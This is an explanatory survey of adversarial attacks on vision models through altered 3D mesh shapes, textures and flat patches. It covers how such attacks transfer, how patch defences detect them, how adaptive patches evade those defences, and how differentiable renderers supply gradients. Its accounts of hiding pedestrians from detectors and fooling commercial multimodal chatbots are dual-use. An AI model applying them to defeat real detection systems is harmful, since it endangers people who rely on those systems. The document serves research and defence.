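# Adversarial 3D Meshes: Attacks Through an Object's Shape and Texture, and Whether They Transfer Between Renderers

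## What is an adversarial 3D mesh?

An adversarial 3D mesh is a digital model of an object that someone has deliberately altered, in shape or surface colour, so that an image of it misleads a computer-vision model. People can still recognise the object in the same image. Research on these meshes is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that make learned models fail. It uses tools from computer graphics, where a program called a renderer turns a description of a 3D scene into a flat image.

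In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) started from plain, single-coloured computer models of objects, including an aeroplane, and very slightly moved the points that define the surface. On the aeroplane's tail fin, neighbouring points moved in similar directions, which kept the surface smooth. A program that names the object in an image labelled the original aeroplane correctly but labelled the altered one "bicycle". They then showed images of this kind to 49 people for two seconds each and asked them to choose between the true name and the wrong one. About 99.3% of the 3,820 answers were right. Choosing between two names is easy, so this result shows that the altered aeroplane still looks more like an aeroplane than a bicycle, but not whether a viewer would notice the dents.

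### Classifiers, detectors and adversarial examples

The program in this example is a classifier, which takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and label the box. YOLOv3, a detector that Xiao and colleagues also attacked, divides the image into a grid and proposes several boxes for every cell. Each box has four coordinates, a score for whether it contains any object, and a probability for every class. To hide a chair, an attacker has to lower its score in all the boxes, since one box with a high enough score is enough for the chair to be detected. For this reason, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, rates detectors as harder to attack than classifiers.

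Both kinds of model learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each of the model's internal weights changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and change the input until the output is wrong.

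Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this with images and named the results "adversarial examples". Given a classifier f that maps pixel values to labels, an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its permitted range. This problem is generally too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l. The method worked on every image they tried in every network they studied, and the changes were barely visible.

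In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, in which many tiny changes, one per pixel, add up to a large change in the output. This explanation led to a much faster attack, which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by a small fixed amount according to the gradient's sign. Far larger models still have this weakness. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

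An attack is targeted if it seeks one chosen wrong answer, as with the aeroplane and "bicycle", and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The distinction also applies to models that do not produce labels. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The untargeted version recolours an object to make the arm's movements differ as much as possible from what they would otherwise be, while the targeted version steers the gripper along a path the attacker chooses. Papers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of test images on which the attack achieves its stated goal. Rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not directly comparable, because on a classifier with a thousand labels an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce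 one specific label.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, who can therefore compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, and "grey-box" covers the range in between. These terms can be ambiguous for 3D objects because the system has two parts, a renderer and a vision model, and the attacker may know one without the other. For example, Xiao and colleagues use "black-box renderer" to mean a renderer that supplies no gradients, but their attacker still has full access to the classifier.

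### From mesh to image

A mesh is a surface made of flat triangles. A computer stores it as a list V of the positions of its corner points, or vertices, and a list F of the three vertices that form each triangle. A cube needs eight vertices and twelve triangles. Attackers prefer much finer meshes. For example, *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) subdivided its objects to more than 10,000 vertices so that the attack had more points to move.

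The mesh also carries a texture T, the colours of its surface. Xiao and colleagues assign one colour to each triangle, while Chen and colleagues wrap a flat image around the object, as is usual in graphics. The full object is S = (V, F, T). A shape attack changes V and normally leaves F alone, while a texture attack changes T.

An image of the object depends on two further things. The camera P is, in the notation of Xiao and colleagues, a set of four numbers: the distance to the object and the angles of azimuth, elevation and tilt. The lighting L lists the directions and colours of the lamps and adds an even background light. If R stands for the renderer, the image is

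I = R(S; P, L).

In simple renderers, R uses the direction each triangle faces to calculate how much light falls on it, then multiplies that light by the triangle's colour. It projects the result onto the image, keeping whatever is nearest the camera. Moving a vertex tilts the triangles that meet there and makes them lighter or darker, which is how an attack can work even on an object of a single colour. A differentiable renderer also computes how every pixel would change if the object changed slightly, so an attacker can calculate the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the mesh.

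The vision model g receives only the image I, so its output is g(R(S; P, L)). The attacker looks for an altered mesh S′ that makes the output g(R(S′; P, L)) wrong.

### What changes when the attacker controls the object

To alter pixels, an attacker must intercept the image between the camera and the model, which an operator can prevent by securing the camera. Altering the object itself requires no such access, but leaves the attacker much less freedom to change the image.

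An attacker who alters a 3D scene can't change pixels independently, because a change to one vertex or one lamp affects many of them at once. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) measured how much harder this makes an attack by attacking the same classifiers through the pixels and through the physical properties of the scene. All the attacks were untargeted and white-box. The figures below are for ResNet-34, a 34-layer network which they had tuned to recognise rendered objects from 55 categories. The last column gives the average size of the change in the final image, so a lower number means a less visible attack.

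| What the attack changes | Success rate | Change in the image (thousandths of the colour range) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.57% | 5.1 |
| Direction the surface faces | 88.41% | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 14.16% | 29.3 |
| Material | 3.43% | 55.2 |
| Surface direction, lighting and material together | 94.85% | 16.4 |

Zeng and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting from pixel attacks and searching for a physical change to the scene that would produce the same image. The mismatch did not shrink, either because no such change exists or because their search could not find it.

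The high figure for surface direction comes from an attack by Zeng and colleagues that set the direction separately at each position in the image, for one fixed camera. Xiao and colleagues object that the result may not correspond to any plausible shape. A mesh gives an attack less freedom because the pixels can't be changed independently. This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, since Xiao and colleagues reached almost 100% success with meshes under a fixed camera and fixed light.

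An adversarial mesh also has to look plausible from many angles, whereas a pixel attack only has to go unnoticed in one picture. People can walk round an object, and a bump that is invisible from the front may stand out in profile. Attackers therefore add a term to their loss function that penalises rough or uneven changes.

The attacker may also have no control over the camera or the light. Liu and colleagues fooled classifiers by altering the lighting, but Xiao and colleagues consider this unrealistic outdoors, where nobody controls the sunlight. Most research has focused on changing the object. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 24 attack papers in *RenderBender* and counted 15 that change texture, seven that change geometry and two that change illumination.

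Unknown viewpoints make an attack's success harder to measure as well as harder to achieve, because classifiers also mislabel unaltered objects. According to Hull and colleagues, Alcorn and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifier Inception-v3 mislabels objects in 97% of possible poses, even though it recognises the same objects in their usual pose. So when a classifier fails to recognise an altered object from an odd angle, the alteration may not be the cause. Xiao and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only combinations of camera and lighting under which their classifiers labelled every original mesh correctly, so their success rates describe views that are easy for the classifier.

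### Networks that read 3D data directly

Some neural networks take 3D data directly as input instead of images. *MeshWalker* (2020) describes a network that classifies a mesh by following random walks over its surface and correctly labels 98.6% of the objects in a standard test set. Other networks take point clouds, which are sets of points in space like those a laser scanner records.

These networks also have adversarial examples. In *Topo-ADV*, Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026) shifted the points of an aeroplane slightly, each by no more than a fixed distance, and PointNet, a widely used point-cloud classifier, classified it as a piano. Unlike the attack that got an aeroplane classified as a bicycle, this one involves no camera, lamp or surface colour.

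The terminology can be confusing because some mesh attacks don't target image models. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021) presents a "Mesh Attack" that, like the attack by Xiao and colleagues, moves vertices without changing how the triangles connect. But it then samples points from the altered surface and passes them to a point-cloud classifier, so its success is not evidence that a photograph of the same object would mislead a model. From here on, "adversarial mesh" means an object that misleads a model through a rendered or photographed image.

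### Three kinds of transfer

An attacker optimises a mesh against one renderer, one set of viewing conditions and one vision model, any of which may be different when the attack is used. "Transfer" means that the attack still succeeds after such a change. In the table, a prime on R, P, L or g marks the part that has changed since the optimisation.

| Kind of transfer | What is new | The model's answer |
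|---|---|---|
| Renderer transfer | The program that makes the image | g(R′(S′; P, L)) |
| Transfer to new viewing conditions | The camera, the lighting or both | g(R(S′; P′, L′)) |
| Model transfer | The vision model | g′(R(S′; P, L)) |

Transfer between models has been studied the longest. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images of handwritten digits for one small network, and a different network misclassified 20.3% of them, while stronger random noise caused no errors. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that pixel attacks prepared on other models had an average success rate of 66.7% on five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. These experiments did not involve a renderer, so they do not show what happens when the renderer changes.

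Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a shape attack can transfer well between models but hardly at all between viewpoints. They altered shapes to fool one classifier, a ResNet, and then tested the images on four other networks. Between 40.1% and 71.1% of the attacks still worked. In a separate test, they kept the classifier and moved the camera. Shapes optimised for a single view succeeded on 0.6% of unseen views, and shapes optimised for five views succeeded on 3.6%. Altered lighting did much better in the same test, succeeding on 29.4% of unseen views when optimised for one view and 64.2% when optimised for five.

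The literature does not always separate transfer between models from robustness to viewing conditions. NIST defines transferability as a relation between models, but under the same heading it discusses expectation over transformation, a technique that addresses viewing conditions by optimising the average result over many random viewpoints or image changes. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies physical robustness and transfer between models as two distinct bottlenecks for attacks with 3D textures.

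A single experiment can also change both the renderer and the classifier. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) tests its objects in several renderers that the attack had not used, including commercial software, and passes the images to eleven classifiers. The attack used two of these classifiers during optimisation, so the results for those two measure only transfer between renderers. The other nine were also new to the attack, so a failure on one of them could come from the change of renderer or the change of classifier.

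## Why can flat adversarial patches be detected, and how reliably?

An adversarial patch is a flat pattern that misleads a vision model from one region of a scene, such as a sticker on a road sign or a print on a T-shirt. A patch is easier to make than an altered mesh because the attacker needs no 3D model of the object. Xiao and colleagues chose to alter objects' shapes partly because they expected defenders to detect added patterns. Later tests of patch defences support that expectation for only some kinds of patch.

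### How an attacker makes a patch

The attacker usually starts from a square of random noise and pastes it onto many training images. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the square step by step, with the same gradient method that alters whole images. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write the goal as

δ* = arg min over δ of E[ L(f(A(x, δ, t)), y) ] + λ L_tv(δ).

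Here A applies a change t, such as a rotation or rescaling, to the patch δ and pastes it onto the image x, f is an object detector, and y is the correct output. If the patch is meant to hide people, L is typically the detector's confidence that a person is there, so the detector stops finding them as L falls. E is the average over the training images, which makes one patch work on photographs the attacker has never seen. L_tv adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how strongly the attacker favours a smooth patch. Most attacks let the patch's pixels take any colour.

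Undefended detectors perform poorly on images containing these patches. Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted them onto people in photographs. They measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or draws boxes where there are none. The 11 detectors averaged 30.7%, where a perfect detector would score 100%. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), newer patches also sharply lowered the precision of seven detectors, which stopped drawing boxes around people wearing a patch.

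### The traces a patch leaves

A patch has to change the model's output from within a small region, and do so in many different images. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, argue that it must therefore hold more information than an ordinary piece of a photograph. They measure this with Shannon entropy. If a share p_i of the pixels in a window has brightness i, the entropy of the window is

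H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0, and a window in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common has an entropy of 8. Tarchoun and colleagues cut small windows from patches and from ordinary photographs, and found that the mean entropy of the patches was about 30% higher. They also tracked a patch that began as a single colour, and during optimisation its entropy soon passed that of natural images and approached that of random noise. They observed this in existing patches and have not proved that every effective patch needs high entropy. The entropy ranges of patches and photographs also overlap, because scenes such as forests and city streets are full of detail too.

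A patch can also be detected by its outline, because the pattern usually has nothing to do with its surroundings and stops abruptly. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) used edge detection to locate patches. On images that contained a patch, the area they marked and the patch's true area overlapped by more than 88% (the shared area divided by the combined area).

The patch also has a disproportionate influence on the output for its size. Covering it often restores the correct answer, whereas covering an equally small part of an ordinary photograph rarely changes the output. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) points out that object detectors use the surroundings to interpret each object, so a patch can disturb the detection of objects some distance away.

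### Finding the patch and removing it

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), a defence for classifiers, searches for a region with this kind of influence. It first computes a heat map of how much each part of the image contributed to the label. It keeps the parts that score above 15% of the maximum, then subtracts those that also support other likely labels. It pastes what remains onto 100 clean images. If the region came from a patch, many of these images will receive the same wrong label. A large region could also cause errors just by covering things up, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents.

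Chou and colleagues tested this on a patch that makes a classifier label images as toasters. They placed it on 400 images, covering about a quarter of each. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of them, and SentiNet caught 333 of these (98.5%) and raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. They then filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The detection rate fell to 93.7% on frames with the patch, and the false alarm rate rose to 9.8% on frames without it. *Jujutsu* (2021), which also starts from a map of influential pixels, reports catching over 97% of attacks with false alarms on 0.67% of images.

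These false-alarm rates matter because most images contain no patch. If ten of 10,000 images contained one, both detectors would raise about ten correct alarms, but SentiNet would also raise about 480 false ones at its rates for digital patches, and Jujutsu about 67.

Jedi, the defence by Tarchoun and colleagues, uses entropy to find patches and does not need access to the model's internals. It slides a window across the image, calculates the entropy at each position, and keeps the positions where it exceeds a threshold that adapts to the image. It discards scattered fragments, which usually come from the edges of ordinary objects. A small neural network then fills in the probable shape of the patch, and Jedi paints over that area with surrounding colours. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, a patch cut a classifier's accuracy from 74.1% to 39.3%, and Jedi raised it to 64.3%.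 Of the images on which the patch had failed, Jedi caused the classifier to get 2.8% wrong.

For Segment and Complete, Liu, Levine and colleagues trained a network on 55,000 attacked images to decide which pixels belong to a patch. They then attacked this network and trained it on the patches that misled it. Because the network may still miss part of a patch, a further step blacks out every square that roughly matches the marked pixels. This is guaranteed to cover a square patch of an expected size as long as the network's errors stay below a set fraction of the patch's area. On COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels cut an object detector's precision from 49.0% to 14.4%, and the defence restored it to 45.0%. Precision on clean images stayed at 49.0%, whereas an older defence that smooths out areas of sharp contrast lowered it to 42.7%.

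### Certified masking

All these defences could fail against a patch that nobody has tried yet. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a stated kind can change the model's answer. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) specifies that this holds even if the attacker knows the model and the defence completely.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) obtains such a proof for any image classifier by covering parts of the image. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is. The proof applies to any image that, before an attack, the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the mask that hides the patch leaves only clean pixels visible, so the classifier gives the correct label whatever second mask is added.

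PatchCleanser first applies each mask on its own and classifies each masked copy. If all the labels match, they are correct, because one of the masks hides the patch. If they differ, PatchCleanser takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask, one at a time. If that copy's label is wrong, the second mask that hides the patch will change it to the correct one. A minority label that stays the same under every second mask is therefore correct, and if there is none, the majority label is correct.

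Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet the condition. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes it as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Real accuracy can be much higher. When Tarchoun and colleagues ran PatchCleanser with a coarse two-by-two grid of masks, it classified 57.0% of attacked images correctly, but the proof covered only 4.9%. A six-by-six grid raised accuracy to 64.0%, about the same as Jedi's, but took roughly ten times as long as Jedi.

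The guarantee also depends on the patch's size. PatchCleanser's main ImageNet results are for a square covering 2% of the image, far smaller than the toaster patch. Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the object the classifier has to recognise. For an altered mesh, the mask would have to hide the whole object.

Certified defences for object detectors are weaker in practice than uncertified ones. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that DetectorGuard, which raises an alert when a patch may be hiding an object, lowers performance on clean images by less than 1%. But in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, which used YOLOv3 as the detector and one patch per person, average precision was 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 87.4% with the best uncertified defence.

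### How well the defences do on the same patches

The inventors of a defence choose the patches they test it on, but Zheng and colleagues ran nine uncertified defences against the same collection of patches. The table gives average precision for detecting people, first as a mean and then for the most damaging attack. SAC stands for Segment and Complete.

| Defence | How it finds a patch | Mean | Worst case |
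|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| SAC | Trained segmentation network | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| NAPGuard | Object detector trained to find only patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| PAD | Regions that do not fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NutNet | Generative model that flags regions unlike clean images | 76.5% | 55.8% |

The best defences recover much of the lost precision, but none is reliable against every attack. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car or a security camera. It also did poorly on photographs of printed patches, because it mistook people for patches and removed them. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet restored more object detections despite locating patches only moderately well. A defence's accuracy at finding patches is therefore a poor guide to how well the object detector will work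 once the defence has been applied.

Segment and Complete did far worse here than in its original tests, and its training data seems to be a large part of the reason. With this defense in place, precision was 4.2% against an "invisibility cloak" patch, which hides its wearer. Precision rose to 71.3% after Zheng and colleagues retrained the defense on their larger collection, which did not include that type of patch.

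*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) gives clearer evidence on false alarms. It introduces a defence, also called SpaNN, that marks the neurons in the attacked network's first layer whose activity exceeds a threshold. The defence repeats this for 20 thresholds and passes the way the clusters of marked neurons change to a small classifier. The paper compares SpaNN with four other defences on photographs of people, using a patch that SpaNN had not seen in training. Each defence was scored on the share of images, clean or attacked, that it judged correctly, so guessing would score 50% on an even mix. Counting only patches that had fooled the object detector, SpaNN scored highest at 90%, compared with 69% for Jedi and 66% for NAPGuard. The object detector was YOLOv2, an early model, so these figures may not carry over to current ones.

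### Natural-looking patches

The patch in that comparison was hard to detect because it looked like a picture of a princess. Attackers make such patches with generative models, which can produce images of dogs or cartoon characters that still mislead a detector.

Zheng and colleagues included two methods of this kind, GNAP and DM-NAP. Segment and Complete changed precision by less than 0.2 percentage points against either of them, but raised it by 12 to 18 points against three more conventional patches. NAPGuard's masks overlapped one conventional patch by 77%, but GNAP patches by only 11%. Jedi also has difficulty locating such patches. Tarchoun and colleagues report that it found 38.8% of them on photographs of people, compared with 87% to 93% of ordinary patches in their other tests.

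Earlier researchers thought that natural-looking patches evade detection because they contain less fine, high-contrast detail than other patches. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds, and conclude that natural-looking patches evade detection because they differ from those the defences were trained to recognise. Consistent with this, retraining raised NAPGuard's precision against DM-NAP from 71.4% to 85.7%.

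But natural-looking patches are also much weaker attacks. With no defence, precision was 73.5% under GNAP and 71.2% under DM-NAP, compared with 34% to 44% under the conventional patches. The defences therefore had less precision to recover, which explains part of their small gains. In tests by Tarchoun and colleagues, natural-looking patches succeeded against classifiers at most 8% of the time.

### Patches optimised against the defence

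An attacker who knows the defence can optimise a patch to evade it. Byrd Victorica and colleagues did this to their own defence by minimising

(1 − γ) × (attack loss) + γ × (SpaNN's detection score),

where a larger γ puts more weight on staying hidden. As γ rose, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the patches lost their power over the object detector even faster. Tarchoun and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they capped the entropy of a patch by merging similar colours. Jedi caught fewer of the capped patches, but the attack success rate fell from 64% to 8%. Chou and colleagues saw it too when they optimised a patch to shrink its region on SentiNet's heat map.

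The researchers behind these results tested their own defences and may not have found the strongest attack. Zheng and colleagues attacked other people's defences and concluded that such attacks can substantially bypass them. Segment and Complete was easy to evade, even though its developers' adaptive attack had lowered precision only from 45.0% to 44.0%. The patches that Byrd Victorica and colleagues made to evade SpaNN escaped Jedi more often than Jedi's developers had reported for attacks aimed at Jedi.

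PAD held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of computing gradients through its large segmentation model. That difficulty is weak protection, because attackers can often approximate a missing gradient. Liu, Levine and colleagues did so to attack a defence that uses JPEG compression, which blurs away fine patterns and has no useful gradient. They treated the compressed image as equal to the original when computing gradients, and precision with this defence fell from 37.2% to 18.0%.

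Patches can therefore be called detectable if they are conspicuous, resemble those in the defence's training data, and come from an attacker who doesn't take the defence into account. Natural-looking patches and patches optimised against the defence often evade detection, but many of them are weaker attacks as a result. Only certified defences can guarantee that a patch won't evade them, and only for patches of limited size on some images.

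### The argument for changing the shape

Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for altering an object's shape. Adding a pattern to a plain surface may make the attack easier to detect, and a patch leaves the object's 3D shape intact, so a defender could still recognise the object by its shape. They did not run a patch detector on patches or on their own meshes, so both reasons are untested.

The entropy measurements make the first point plausible. A plain surface under even light has an entropy close to zero, while a typical patch has an entropy close to that of random noise. The argument is weaker for objects that are already patterned, such as a bus covered in advertisements.

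Some indirect evidence supports the second point. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface colours of ten kinds of object in a simulator to hide them from object detectors. They succeeded in all eight trials with traffic lights, but in only one of ten with pedestrians and none of ten with fire hydrants. They suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants mainly by their outline, which colour cannot change. Another possible cause they mention is that the simulator fits textures to some objects differently from others.

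### Viewpoint, lighting and patches that are not in the scene

Even without a defence, a flat patch works only when the camera can see it clearly. From the side it looks like a narrow strip, and from far away its detail blurs. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. The patches did less harm as the camera moved away, with average precision rising from 60% to 85%. They also did less harm in brighter light. With defences running, precision was lowest when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on.

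Wrapping the pattern around the whole object helps only partly. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues tested RAUCA, a published texture that covers an entire car. It hid the car completely from a fixed, raised camera at noon, but when the camera flew over or circled the car, the detector's average precision was between 49% and 59%.

Many simulator tests miss these effects because the patch is never part of the simulated scene. The researcher puts a plain green rectangle on the simulated object, renders the image, finds the rectangle's corners, and pastes the patch over it. The pasted patch does not respond to the scene's lighting as a real one would. An error of a couple of pixels in locating the corners can also change the patch's appearance from one frame to the next, whereas a printed patch would stay the same. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues argue that this method makes attacks look stronger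 than they are and defences look weaker.

An earlier paper, *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025), reports that patches optimised in this way often fail when placed in the simulated scene, where light and material change their colours. It supports this with an illustrated example and earlier studies, so the size of the effect is unclear. To address the problem, the paper proposes optimising the pattern through a differentiable renderer that includes the scene's lighting and perspective.

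The evidence on detection has the same problem, because Zheng and colleagues and Byrd Victorica and colleagues also pasted patches onto finished photographs for their large comparisons. A pasted patch keeps its full contrast in deep shadow, which could make it easier to detect than a printed one.

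## How does a differentiable renderer tell an attacker what to change?

A differentiable renderer calculates how moving a vertex would change a pixel by working backwards through the steps that produced the pixel. Ordinary calculus works for most of these steps but fails at the edges of surfaces, where a small movement can suddenly switch a pixel from one surface to another. Differentiable renderers differ mainly in how they handle these pixels and in how much of light's behaviour they simulate.

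### From a triangle to a pixel

The renderer that Xiao and colleagues used takes four steps. It first works out which way each triangle faces. This direction is the triangle's normal, a vector n of length 1 at right angles to the surface. For a triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, the cross product of two edges gives

n = (v₁ − v₂) × (v₂ − v₃) / |(v₁ − v₂) × (v₂ − v₃)|.

The second step calculates how much light falls on the triangle:

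s = a + Σ cₖ max(lₖ · n, 0).

Here a is the even background light, cₖ is the brightness of lamp k, and lₖ is a vector of length 1 that points towards the lamp. The product lₖ · n is the cosine of the angle between lₖ and the normal n. It is 1 when the triangle directly faces the lamp and 0 when the light runs parallel to its surface. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents a lamp behind the triangle from subtracting light.

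The renderer then multiplies s by the triangle's own colour t, separately for red, green and blue. Finally, it projects the triangles onto the image and gives each pixel the colour of the triangle nearest the camera at that pixel.

For example, a triangle has corners at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and a grey value of 0.8, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The background light is 0.3, and a lamp of brightness 0.7 shines from the direction (0, 0.707, 0.707). The triangle's normal is (0, 0, 1), which is 45 degrees from the lamp's direction, so the cosine is 0.707 and s = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.707 = 0.795. The pixel's brightness is 0.8 × 0.795 = 0.636.

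Raising the third corner by 0.05, from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0.05), tips the normal away from the lamp to about (0, −0.050, 0.999) and lowers the cosine to 0.671. The table shows the result of this movement, both under this lamp and under one straight in front of the triangle. The last column is measured in the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

| Direction of the lamp | Brightness before | Brightness after | Change in grey levels |
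|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.707, 0.707) | 0.636 | 0.616 | 5.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.2 |

The movement has almost no effect under the frontal lamp because a cosine hardly changes near its maximum. Rounding to whole grey levels would remove even that small effect. A shape attack can therefore change the image much more when the light comes from the side.

### Working backwards

Let C be the cost that the attacker wants to reduce, such as the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label. Liu, Tao and colleagues calculate the effect of the vertex positions V on C with the chain rule:

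dC/dV = dC/dI · dI/dN · dN/dV.

The first factor measures how the cost changes with each pixel of the image I, and it comes from the classifier, as in a pixel attack. The second measures how the pixels change with the normals N, and the third measures how the normals change with the vertices.

For the example triangle, the second factor is the surface colour times the lamp's brightness times its direction: 0.8 × 0.7 × (0, 0.707, 0.707) = (0, 0.396, 0.396). The third factor depends on the height vector h, the shortest vector from the opposite edge to the corner that moves:

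dn/dv = −h nᵀ / |h|².

Liu, Tao and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, but the sign is needed when h points towards the corner. For the third corner, h is (0, 1, 0), so raising the corner by a small distance d changes the normal by (0, −d, 0) and the brightness by −0.396d. For d = 0.05, this predicts that the brightness falls by 0.0198, and it actually fell by 0.0203. The prediction is slightly off because the gradient gives the slope at one point, and the slope changes as the corner moves.

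The same calculation gives +0.396 for raising the first corner and 0 for the second. The three numbers add up to zero, as they should, since raising the whole triangle doesn't tilt it. If a darker pixel would reduce the cost, the attacker raises the third corner, lowers the first and leaves the second alone. Each step of the attack updates all the vertices at once,

V ← V − γ dC/dV,

where γ sets the size of the step. A triangle usually covers many pixels, and a vertex belongs to several triangles, so the gradient for one vertex is a sum over all the pixels it affects. If each triangle has a single colour, its pixels must all become lighter or darker together. Where the classifier's gradient calls for a mixture, the contributions partly cancel.

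The formula for the normal also shows that a triangle tilts only when a corner moves along the normal. Sliding a corner within the triangle's plane leaves its brightness unchanged, so this gradient pushes surfaces in or out but never sideways. The gradient is zero for a triangle that faces away from every lamp, and for the example triangle under the frontal lamp, where brightness is already at its maximum.

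### Why fine meshes are easier to attack

Dividing by |h|² makes small triangles more sensitive to a given displacement. If the example triangle is shrunk to a tenth of its size, with corners at (0, 0, 0), (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), raising the third corner by 0.005, a tenth of the earlier displacement, produces the same normal as before, and the brightness again falls from 0.636 to 0.616.

A triangle a tenth as wide covers only a hundredth of the area, so an attacker has to tilt many small triangles to affect as many pixels as one large one. But neighbouring small triangles can tilt in opposite directions, which produces a pattern of light and dark from ripples a tenth as high. A flat surface built from a few large triangles can't ripple this way. This is one reason attackers subdivide their meshes before they start and penalise rough surfaces.

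Xiao and colleagues found that their attacks moved vertices most in sharply curved areas close to the camera, such as edges. Their explanation is that moving a vertex there greatly changes the normals and therefore the shading.

### Colour, light and camera

The gradient for colour is simpler. Brightness is t × s, so its derivative with respect to t is s, or 0.795 in the example. Lowering t from 0.8 to about 0.775 has the same effect on brightness as raising the corner by 0.05. Recolouring a triangle doesn't move its edges, so a texture attack avoids the difficulty with outlines.

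If the texture is a flat image wrapped around the object, each pixel usually shows a blend of several points in that image, and the renderer has to share the gradient among them. In *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*, Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) reconstructed a sphere's texture from pictures taken at widely varying distances. The result matched the original much more closely when the renderer averaged the texture over the area each pixel covers (32.9 decibels, against 25.6 without averaging, where higher is better).

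A renderer can calculate gradients for the lighting and the camera in the same way. Liu, Tao and colleagues replace individual lamps with light from all directions, which they describe with 49 spherical harmonics for each colour channel. Spherical harmonics are smooth patterns on a sphere that play the same role as sine waves do in analysing sound. The first few are enough to reproduce a matt object under distant light with an error of about 1%. Brightness is still a smooth function of the normal, so the chain rule works as before.

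### What happens at an edge

The chain rule describes how a triangle's colour changes, but it assumes that each pixel keeps showing the same triangle. For example, a triangle of brightness 0.8 might have a vertical right edge against a background of brightness 0.2. A simple renderer samples only the centre of each pixel, so as the edge moves right, a background pixel stays at 0.2 until the edge reaches its centre, then jumps to 0.8. The derivative of the pixel's brightness with respect to the edge's position is zero before and after the jump, so the gradient does not show that moving the edge would brighten the pixel.

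For this reason, *GenDR* (2022) points out that conventional renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere in the strict mathematical sense, but their gradients are not necessarily useful. The survey *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) still describes these sudden changes as a central challenge.

The problem comes from looking at a single point. A real camera sensor collects light over an area, and the average over a whole pixel changes smoothly. If the triangle covers a share q of the pixel, the average brightness is

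I = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q),

and its derivative with respect to q is 0.6. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering*, explain that the full derivative has two parts. The interior part covers changes in brightness within each surface. The boundary part adds up, along every visible edge, the difference in brightness between the two sides times the speed at which the edge moves. In this example the interior part is zero and the boundary part is 0.6.

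### Ignoring the edges

Liu, Tao and colleagues leave out the boundary part because they argue that a small enough movement won't change which surface is visible. That is true of almost any single pixel, but not of a whole outline. If an outline shifts by a tenth of a pixel, it crosses the centres of about one in ten of the pixels along it, and each of those changes by the full 0.6. The average change along the outline is therefore 0.06, as the boundary part predicts. Smaller steps don't make this effect negligible compared with shading, because both effects shrink in proportion to the movement.

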